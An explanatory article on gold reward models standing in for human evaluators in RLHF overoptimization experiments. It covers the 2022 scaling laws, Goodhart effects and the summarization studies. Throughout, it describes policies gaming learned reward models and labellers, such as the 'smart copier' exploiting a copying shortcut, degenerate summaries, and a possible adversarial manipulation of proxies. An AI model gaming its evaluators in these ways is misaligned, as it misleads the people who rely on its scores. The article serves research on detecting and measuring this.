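# Gold reward models as substitutes for human evaluators in overoptimization experiments

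## What a gold reward model stands in for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers optimize the language model to score well under the second model. Because the second model's predictions are imperfect, optimizing hard against them can make the answers worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. It begins when further gains in the second model's score lower the score under the judge that serves as the reference.

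Measuring overoptimization takes a very large number of judgments from a reference judge, and human judgments are expensive. Since 2022, many experiments have therefore used a large learned model, called the gold reward model, instead of people. It labels the training data and later grades the result. What exactly the gold model replaces determines whether these experiments show how the errors of real human evaluators behave under optimization.

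### Training from preferences

The policy, which is the language model being trained, first learns from example answers that people have written. It then produces several responses to the same prompt, and a labeller marks which of two is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this procedure used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors each ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model's data covered about 33,000 prompts.

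A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is usually a language model with a single numerical output in place of its last layer: it takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a reward r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects rewards to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference between two rewards is thus the log odds that a labeller picks one response over the other. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

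loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response that the labeller chose and y_l the one that the labeller rejected. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response is far ahead and grows large when it is far behind. Only differences enter the formula, so a reward of 1.3 has no meaning except beside another reward from the same model.

Developers can use the finished reward model for reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and subtracted a penalty from the reward for moving the policy away from its starting point. Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's parameters. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the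 highest reward, so a larger n means stronger optimization.

Researchers usually report the amount of optimization as a KL distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))], averaged over responses y from π

It measures how much more likely the optimized policy's typical responses have become, on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an unchanged policy has a distance of zero. For best-of-n sampling most papers use the formula

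KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as earlier papers had assumed, the exact distance. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, sampling selects the better output almost every time, but its probability has only doubled, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws, which is the usual situation with long texts.

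The amount of optimization that a given KL distance represents depends on the method. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert notes that reinforcement learning covers much more KL distance than best-of-n sampling does.

### Evaluator error and proxy error

Between the goal of training and the number that drives it lies a chain of three links: what is wanted, what the labeller prefers, and what the proxy predicts. The proxy, or proxy reward model, is the learned scorer against which researchers optimize the policy. Write w for the worth of a response, h for the value that the labeller's preferences assign to it, and r for its proxy score, all on one scale. The total error of the score then splits in two:

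r − w = (h − w) + (r − h)

The term h − w is evaluator error, the difference between what the labeller prefers and what is actually wanted. The term r − h is proxy error, the difference between the proxy's scores and the preferences of the labeller whose choices trained it.

Some evaluator error has ordinary causes. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that their labellers had not written the prompts, so a labeller could misread what a user intended. Lambert says the whole method assumes that ratings from labellers in a controlled setting mirror what the eventual users want. Even h is an idealization, because real preferences are not a single consistent number. *Lecture 8*, part of the teaching material for Lambert's *RLHF Book*, notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular when the material is complex, and have several dimensions.

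Proxy error arises because a reward model has limited data and limited capacity. Ouyang and colleagues measured part of it by splitting their labellers into five groups, training reward models on four groups and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the held-out labellers. Neither figure measures evaluator error, since a reward model that predicted every choice would also reproduce the labellers' mistakes. Lambert makes a related distinction between overoptimization and overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns higher proxy scores even on new prompts, but those higher scores no longer reflect progress toward the goal.

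Errors of either kind can be random or systematic. Random labelling errors, such as a slip of the mouse, do not depend on the content of the response, and they average out over many labels. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of response, as when labellers favor length for its own sake. Suppose that 70% of careful labels would go to response A over response B, and that a random quarter of all labels then flip. A's share falls to 60%, and enough labels will still show that A is ahead. Random flips at any rate below one half move A's share closer to 50% but never below it. If B is longer, a preference for length can push A's share below 50%, and collecting more labels then makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

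Agreement between labellers is a poor guide to evaluator error. The training labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Random slips and differences of taste lower that number, but a bias that all the labellers share does not. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of model judges, whose disagreement gives information about the errors peculiar to each judge but not about an error common to all.

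### How evaluator error becomes zero

In a gold-model experiment, the gold reward model scores both responses in each pair and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. Researchers train a smaller proxy on these labels, optimize the policy against the proxy, and then grade the policy with the same gold model. The gold score g therefore replaces both h in labeling and w in grading. Evaluator error, h − w, becomes g − g, which is zero, so all the overoptimization comes from proxy error.

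*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which introduced the design, names as its main limitation that the setting does not capture a further source of overoptimization, the mismatch between labels and human intent. Later work keeps the same arrangement. In the theoretical part of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward encodes human preferences and "is never observed". In the experiments, however, a 70-billion-parameter model supplies it, and the researchers can read its value for any response. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) accordingly calls its gold judge a learned anchor, not an independent measure of human writing quality.

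Suppose that developers care only about correctness, but human raters score an answer by its correctness plus half of its confidence. Lambert mentions preference data with a similar bias, which overweights confidence relative to accuracy. Suppose also that a gold model reproduces the raters' scores exactly, and that a proxy trained on its labels makes one error of its own, adding 0.3 to the score for each unit of padding.

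| Policy | Correctness | Confidence | Padding | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Optimization moves the policy from A to B and on to C, and the proxy score rises throughout. Between A and B the gold score rises from 1.0 to 1.3 while correctness falls from 1.0 to 0.8, because the gold model reproduces the raters' mistake about confidence. Between B and C the gold score falls as well, because the gold model, unlike the proxy, does not reward padding. Researchers who had only the gold score would count the change from A to B as an improvement and report that overoptimization began after B, when judged by correctness it began after A.

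Only a direct check of correctness would reveal the loss. If the raters came back to grade the policies, they too would give B a score of 1.3.

Making the labels noisier doesn't help either, though some experiments have tried it to bring the gold model closer to real people. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, mislabelled 25% of their pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Aouad and colleagues drew some of their labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Both procedures add random error to the labels used to train the proxy, but still grade the policy by the clean gold score. In the invented example, a lead of 0.3 means that raters choose B over A 57% of the time. Flipping a random quarter of the labels lowers that to 54%, so most labels still favour B.

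### Why researchers use gold models anyway

Researchers use gold reward models mainly because collecting enough human labels would cost too much. Gao and colleagues explained that estimating preference rates takes many labels, that the effects are small, and that fitting a curve requires many separate measurements. Estimating a preference rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent labels, and this gives only one point on one curve. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Producing these 12.5 million answers and scoring them with both proxy and gold models took about 700 hours of A100 GPU time. A person spending one minute on each answer would need more than 200,000 hours. Aouad and colleagues' test set has just over a million responses, 8,192 for each of 128 prompts.

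A fixed model also gives the same response the same score every time, so researchers can change one part of an experiment and hold the rest constant. When Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of label noise, they kept the same initial models, stream of comparisons and test responses, so that any difference came from the noise. Human labellers can score the same response differently if their standards drift over the months of a project.

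Coste and colleagues explain that researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. Their own gold model had 7 billion parameters and their largest proxy had 1.3 billion. This size gap reasonably imitates a learner that cannot fully capture its labeller's preferences, but the setup does not represent a labeller whose judgments fail to reflect the intended goal.

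### What would have to match

We could still learn something about human judges from a gold-model result if learned scorers erred as humans do in the respects that matter under optimization, including how much of the error is systematic and which responses it affects. There is reason to doubt that they do. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), moving to automatic signals makes supervision more scalable but also changes the source of error, and language-model judges are biased towards certain positions in a list, wordy answers and their own output. If people and models err on different responses, optimizing against them will produce different policies, even if they err equally often.

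Best-of-n sampling keeps only the highest-scoring response, so the size of a judge's rarest errors matters more than its average accuracy. Gao and colleagues worked out a simple case in which the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Each additional unit of proxy score then adds, on average, Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) units of gold score. If the variances are equal, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score on average, and it keeps rising however hard the proxy is optimized. This result can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the true worth of responses is not also heavy-tailed, the top score in a large sample may come almost entirely from error. Measuring a judge's agreement rate on ordinary pairs gives very little information about the tails of its error.

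The remaining comparison is exploitability, or how easily optimization finds responses that a judge greatly overrates. A large error does no harm if the policy never produces the response that triggers it. Best-of-n sampling can only select responses that the starting policy occasionally produces, while reinforcement learning can gradually move towards responses that the starting policy would almost never produce. In the invented example, the raters' weakness was easy to exploit because a policy can sound more confident without becoming more accurate. If the raters had overrated only some rare string of words, a policy would have needed far more search to exploit the error.

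## The 2022 experiment that replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter model

Gao and colleagues built their experiment from InstructGPT's components but took preferences from a gold model instead of human labellers. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. The experiment's only human judgments were therefore the labels contractors had given for the earlier project, and nobody rated the new policies' answers.

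### The design

All the models began as pretrained GPT-3 networks of various sizes. Gao and colleagues first trained a policy, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The policy then generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred, even if the two scores were nearly equal. They had also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier. They collected 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for testing.

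The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000 comparisons. They left out two smaller proxies because these barely beat chance. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. In nearly all the PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so the reward did not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point.

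To make the models comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.8 is therefore 0.8 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

### Two laws for the gold score

As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. A short formula described the gold curve for each method. Both formulas use the square root of the KL distance, d = √KL, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy.

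Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted for a particular method and proxy. Roughly, α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β measures how fast that gain shrinks as distance grows.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β)

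For reinforcement learning:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and R = βe^(α/β − 1)

The best-of-n score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), which one caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the highest score.

As a hypothetical example, suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling then peaks at a gold score of 0.8 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which requires about 150 samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning peaks at a gold score of 0.9 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats.

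| KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −0.42 | 0.90 |

At 10 nats, best-of-n sampling has already lost a third of its peak gain, while reinforcement learning is still improving. (The figure for best-of-n at 20 nats is theoretical, since it would take more than a billion samples per prompt.)

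Best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting policy, and its KL distance from that policy grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and in the experiments the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL distance cannot be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

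The researchers had chosen both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. They settled on the formula for best-of-n sampling after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where the formula predicted the new gold scores well. In the invented case, the score would fall from 0.76 to 0.53 between 6 and 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning passed a weaker test, in which they fitted it to the low-KL data and extrapolated to the rest. This formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

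Aouad and colleagues later explained why the gold score should at first rise with the square root of KL. Assume that the gold rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a policy within K nats of the starting policy can then gain at most

K/t + tσ²/2

This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With gold scores scaled to σ = 1, no policy could gain more than about 1.41d, and the hypothetical best-of-n policy initially gains 57% of that. The bound does not explain why the gold score later falls.

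### What moves the peak

Larger proxies overoptimized less. For both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's parameter count grew. α also changed smoothly for best-of-n sampling, but hardly changed for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size. In the invented best-of-n case, halving β would move the peak from 4 nats to 16 and double its height.

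Part of this improvement depends on the target being a model. Optimizing against a perfect copy of the gold model would never lower the gold score, but a policy optimized against a perfect copy of human raters could still exploit the raters' mistakes.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need much less data than smaller ones to pass this threshold, but Gao and colleagues warned that this result contradicted some of their other internal findings and might be peculiar to the setup.

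The 2022 experiment yielded no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one, in which the best achievable gold score grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They tested it with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for growth with √M. Growth with log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The results are stronger evidence against fast growth than for any one formula. Returns from more data are small in any case, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

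Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which are too few sizes to establish a trend. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The most surprising result was that, at a given KL distance, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The penalty acted like stopping the training early. In a forum discussion of the paper, Leo Gao, posting as leogao, expressed less confidence in this result than in the others because it had appeared in other environments but not with some other training settings.

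Gao and colleagues also used their law to predict the effect of collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose that developers retrain the proxy k times, each time after the policy has moved a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. In the invented case, four rounds would add about 1.2 to a peak of 0.9. The formula must break down when rounds are very short. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Overoptimization tended to shrink over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the benchmark's reference preferences. Fresh labels reduce proxy error, but they leave evaluator error unchanged if the same biased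 judge supplies them in every round.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpreted their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy, which distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial versions of the law.

Regressional effects come from noise, as in the simple case of a proxy score X̂ that is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. The full formula for the expected gold score at a proxy score of x is

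E[X | X̂ = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the slope of a regression of X on X + Z, where X is the gold score and Z is the noise. Because the noise is independent of the gold score, the covariance of X and X + Z is Var(X), and the variance of X + Z is Var(X) + Var(Z). The slope is therefore Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is always positive, so this kind of noise makes optimization less effective but never lowers the expected gold score.

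This effect alone cannot explain the curves, because the observed gold score did fall. Either the noise violates the formula's assumptions, for example by being heavy-tailed, or another effect contributes. Gao and colleagues linked the regressional effect to α. Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to d, and α falls short of their slope by the amount lost to noise.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the decline in gold reward, and therefore β, to extremal effects, which arise when optimization produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxies because they score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

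Later experiments support the extremal explanation more directly. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) classed a response that a policy wrote during training as unfamiliar if it contained any token that would be very improbable in the proxy's training data. They paired each response with one from the starting policy and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher. In three runs, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs with familiar responses, but only 58% to 62% of pairs with unfamiliar ones. The share of unfamiliar responses rose as training went on. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a proxy's accuracy fell towards chance (50%) as an ordinary reinforcement learning run moved far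 from its starting policy.

Causal effects occur when the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a proxy may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that contain no more information. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like the regressional effect in their data.

An adversarial effect requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this effect because they considered their models too weak to produce it. They warned that the laws might break down once models became capable enough to do so.

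It is unclear how well these effects can be told apart, since a curve with two fitted constants cannot by itself identify four causes. A reader of the forum post doubted that they separate neatly, and leogao agreed that beyond one part of the regressional effect the boundaries are "a bit blurry".

### What the gold score leaves out

Gao and colleagues applied all four effects to the difference between the proxy and the gold model. Their experiment does not cover the mismatch between labels and human intent, and they called this omission their "main limitation". In their simplest example of such a mismatch, a labeller chooses an option that only appears to match what the labeller wants. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In the forum post, leogao added that this mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer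 alignment", the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want.

Gao and colleagues printed an example in which the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. The prompt was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy selected the right answer, a sponge, which received a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it selected a description of a tornado, which received −0.34, and with 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes, which received 0.55. Going from 10 samples to 30,000 therefore raised the gold score while replacing a correct answer with an incorrect one. Gao and colleagues included the example to show that single questions do not follow the average trend. One riddle cannot show how often such errors occur, and the experiment had no means of counting them.

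Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their results might not transfer to real settings because different reward models are substantially correlated. Their gold model and proxies shared an architecture and a family of pretrained networks, so they may well have shared some errors. If both overrate confident answers, for instance, a policy can become more confident without losing gold score. The gold curve would then peak later and fall less than a curve based on careful human judgments. Researchers have since measured how strongly the errors of different models correlate.

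### How later papers describe the result

Papers that cite the 2022 experiment often fail to distinguish a gold model from people. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, cite it when describing policies that score well but deviate from "true human objectives". Dai and colleagues label the gold reward in their opening diagram as the actual human objectives. Aouad and colleagues call labelling by a 70-billion-parameter model a "real-world annotation setup", though they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

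Other papers describe the result more carefully. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that optimization past a certain point lowers the reward "measured by a gold reward model", which is what Gao and colleagues observed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) first describes the result as a decline in ground-truth performance, but then explains that the ground truth was a gold model standing in for human labels, and that the same caveat applies to conclusions about deployed systems.

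The laws show that optimizing against a learned scorer that imperfectly imitates a fixed target can eventually lower the target score, and that the decline is regular enough to forecast. In RLHF, proxies that learn from people also have limited data and capacity, so they probably have errors of the same kind. But α and β describe one gold model and its imitators. They don't measure how often people prefer the wrong answer, or how much more often they would do so once a policy had learned what pleases them.

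### The design in 2025 and 2026

The design has become the usual way to test remedies for overoptimization because it is cheap and gives clear curves. Dai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model on 57,000 preference pairs, used it to relabel 30,000 pairs, and trained proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters on the new labels. For a second dataset, the gold model's training data included 20,000 comparisons made by GPT-4 rather than by people.

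Ono and colleagues used a gold model to label the training pairs and grade the final policies, and also to guide the choice of training settings for every method they compared. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the smaller policies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The training method they proposed gives less weight to a response if a small change in the proxy would flip it from above average to below average. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, this method beat human-written reference summaries 60% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

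These win rates show how heavily results now depend on the gold model. GPT-4.1 Nano rated summaries from a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with the new method above the human reference in 91% of cases. The study involved no human subjects, so it cannot show whether this reflects real quality or a preference for the way models write.

The design is also used beyond reward models that output a single number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses it to study generative judges, which write out their verdicts. Other researchers use it for training with rubrics, where a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trains against one judge, and every 20 steps a stronger judge from a different model family also grades it. The paper states that this gold judge "is not ground truth", but argues that a fixed bias would only shift the gold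 curve by a constant and could not make it fall while the proxy curve rises.

That argument works for a bias that adds the same amount to every response, but many biases depend on the response. If the gold judge underrates long answers and the policy learns to write longer ones, the gold score can fall even though the answers are no worse. If both judges overrate length, the gold score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

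*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single gold judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. The paper also compares each model's verdicts with those of medical and science graders. The F1 scores, which account for both missed and false positives, were 79 to 81 out of 100, so the models agreed with the graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. The 2022 gold model's scores for new answers had no such check against human judgment. The comparison does not show that people and the panel would still agree about responses from a policy trained to satisfy the panel, or that the human graders were right.

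### A test outside the synthetic setting

Researchers had used human judgments to plot a curve of this kind for summarization in 2020, but Dai and colleagues observed that "nearly all prior works" on overoptimization relied on synthetic settings. They explained that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training. They also noted that models judge more consistently than people do. This difference concerns random error, which researchers can imitate with noisy labels, and does not cover systematic human error.

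To address the problem, Dai and colleagues added what they called a non-synthetic experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset, without having a gold model relabel it. Then they optimized a policy against it in three ways: with ordinary PPO, with an ensemble that uses the lowest of several reward scores, and with their own method, which penalizes tokens that would be improbable in the reward model's training data. They saved each policy after 79 and 158 training steps and compared the policies' answers in pairs.

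GPT-4o judged these comparisons, and no people took part. Dai and colleagues say they used it to emulate human behaviour, yet they refer to "human evaluation" when discussing the results.

| Training method | Win rate against starting policy, step 79 | Win rate against starting policy, step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Penalty on improbable tokens | 57.5% | 61.5% |

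The proxy reward rose throughout for all three methods, so the PPO result fits the usual pattern of overoptimization. PPO's decline was modest by Dai and colleagues' own measure, although they call it severe. The later PPO policy still won 47.4% of its comparisons with the earlier one.

The experiment is less circular than a standard gold-model study because GPT-4o, which graded the answers, did not label the reward model's training data for the experiment. A fall in the win rate could therefore come from flawed labels or from a reward model that learned them imperfectly. The experiment cannot separate these causes, however, and it measures agreement with GPT-4o.

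Duan and colleagues included a small human evaluation. They developed a reward model meant to rely less on features such as length, and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against it. Two experts with PhD backgrounds then compared its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, without knowing which was which. One preferred the trained policy in 52% of cases and the original in 42%. The other preferred the trained policy in 50% and the original in 20%, and called the rest ties. GPT-4.1, judging a larger set, chose the trained policy in 50% of cases and the original in 22%. The first expert's margin was 5 answers out of 50, which could easily be chance. The experts also saw only the final policy, so we cannot tell whether human ratings had peaked earlier in training.

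## Summarization experiments judged by people

Before the 2022 experiment, two OpenAI studies of text summarization used human labellers for both roles that the gold model later took over. People supplied the comparisons that trained the reward model and judged the policies optimized against it. In the 2019 study, labellers kept approving of summaries that the researchers thought were poor. In the 2020 study, labellers judged the policy's summaries less favourably once optimization had moved the policy far enough from its starting point.

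### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers hired through Scale AI saw four summaries of a text and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model on up to 60,000 such choices per dataset and optimized the policy against it with PPO and a KL penalty. As the policy changed, they collected labels on its latest summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times.

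In the final test, three labellers judged the summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority vote decided the result. The reference summaries for Reddit posts were the posters' own, and those for news articles were the news sites' highlights.

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy beat the reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text beat the reference summary | 97% | 89% |
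| Trained policy beat the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

The policy had become what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, while skipping greetings and other preamble. Training raised the share of summaries that opened with the first three words of the text from 1.3% to 28.3% on Reddit and from 10.4% to 77.6% on news.

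This preference was partly justified, because the instructions told labellers to penalize invented information and did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the trained policy's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a policy trained to imitate the references. But accuracy does not explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a fast way to judge summaries, and concluded that the labellers were not evaluating the quality the researchers wanted.

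The value h that the labellers' preferences assigned to summaries rose much further than the summaries' worth w. The labellers' shortcut did little harm while the policy rarely copied, but optimization made copying common. Repeated retraining could not correct the mistake because every new batch of labels contained it.

A gold model trained on these labels would have learned to score copied summaries highly. Its score would have risen as the policy copied more, so the experiment would have appeared successful, as it did when the labellers judged the summaries. The researchers warned that evaluating a model with the same labellers who trained it is "perilous", because a good result shows only that the model has fitted their judgments. The researchers found the problem by reading the summaries, counting copied sentences and doubting a 96% win rate over human writing.

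The agreement rates also suggest that the labellers may have shared a bias. Choosing at random among the four options would give 25% agreement. On Reddit posts, two labellers chose the same summary 46% of the time, a labeller and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. If the labellers had only made random errors, they should have agreed with careful researchers more often than with one another. They did so on a separate task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, where two labellers agreed 38% of the time and a labeller and a researcher 44%. However, the figures involving researchers are uncertain by about five percentage points, and they describe text from the starting policy, before optimization.

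The same study included a forerunner of the gold-model design, in which a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the labellers for the story task. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy scored almost as well on the classifier as one optimized against it directly. Yet people preferred the continuations of a policy trained on 5,000 human choices in 77% of cases. The classifier was a cruder substitute than a gold model because it was not trained on these labellers' choices, but the result shows that a policy can score well with a synthetic judge without producing the text people prefer.

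### Closer supervision of the labellers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to correct problems with the labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to control. They also trained labellers on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers had to write down what a summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

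On pairs of summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained only on human examples, labellers agreed with researchers about as often (77% ± 2 points) as researchers agreed with one another (73% ± 4 points). Guessing would give 50%. Some of the remaining disagreement was random, since using the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on part of the training data. Researchers who discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time.

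These figures suggest that evaluator error was small if the researchers' judgments are taken as the standard, but mistakes shared by labellers and researchers would not show up in them. The figures also apply only to ordinary summaries. Agreement fell to about 65% when both summaries came from the same optimized policy.

The new labellers' ratings help to show how much of the 2019 result was error. On news articles, they too preferred the first three sentences to the reference, rating them 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54. They had good reason to mark some references down: the researchers examined 20 cases where the gap was especially large and found that 13 of the references omitted a key point and 10 contained information absent from the article. On Reddit posts, however, the new labellers rated simple copying poorly, whereas the 2019 labellers had preferred the first three sentences to the reference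 97% of the time. Closer supervision probably explains much of this reversal, though the later study also filtered the posts and used references of a different length.

### Optimizing until the labellers objected

To test how far they could trust a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a series of policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter one, with KL penalties of different strengths. Three of the policies, with penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting policy. The policy that moved furthest reached about 250 nats. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

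Labellers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, their preference for the summaries fell below the reward model's prediction and then declined. Eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with human preference, giving higher scores to policies that people liked less. At 250 nats, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Summaries of unrelated posts repeated the same odd phrases, though they still conveyed the rough gist.

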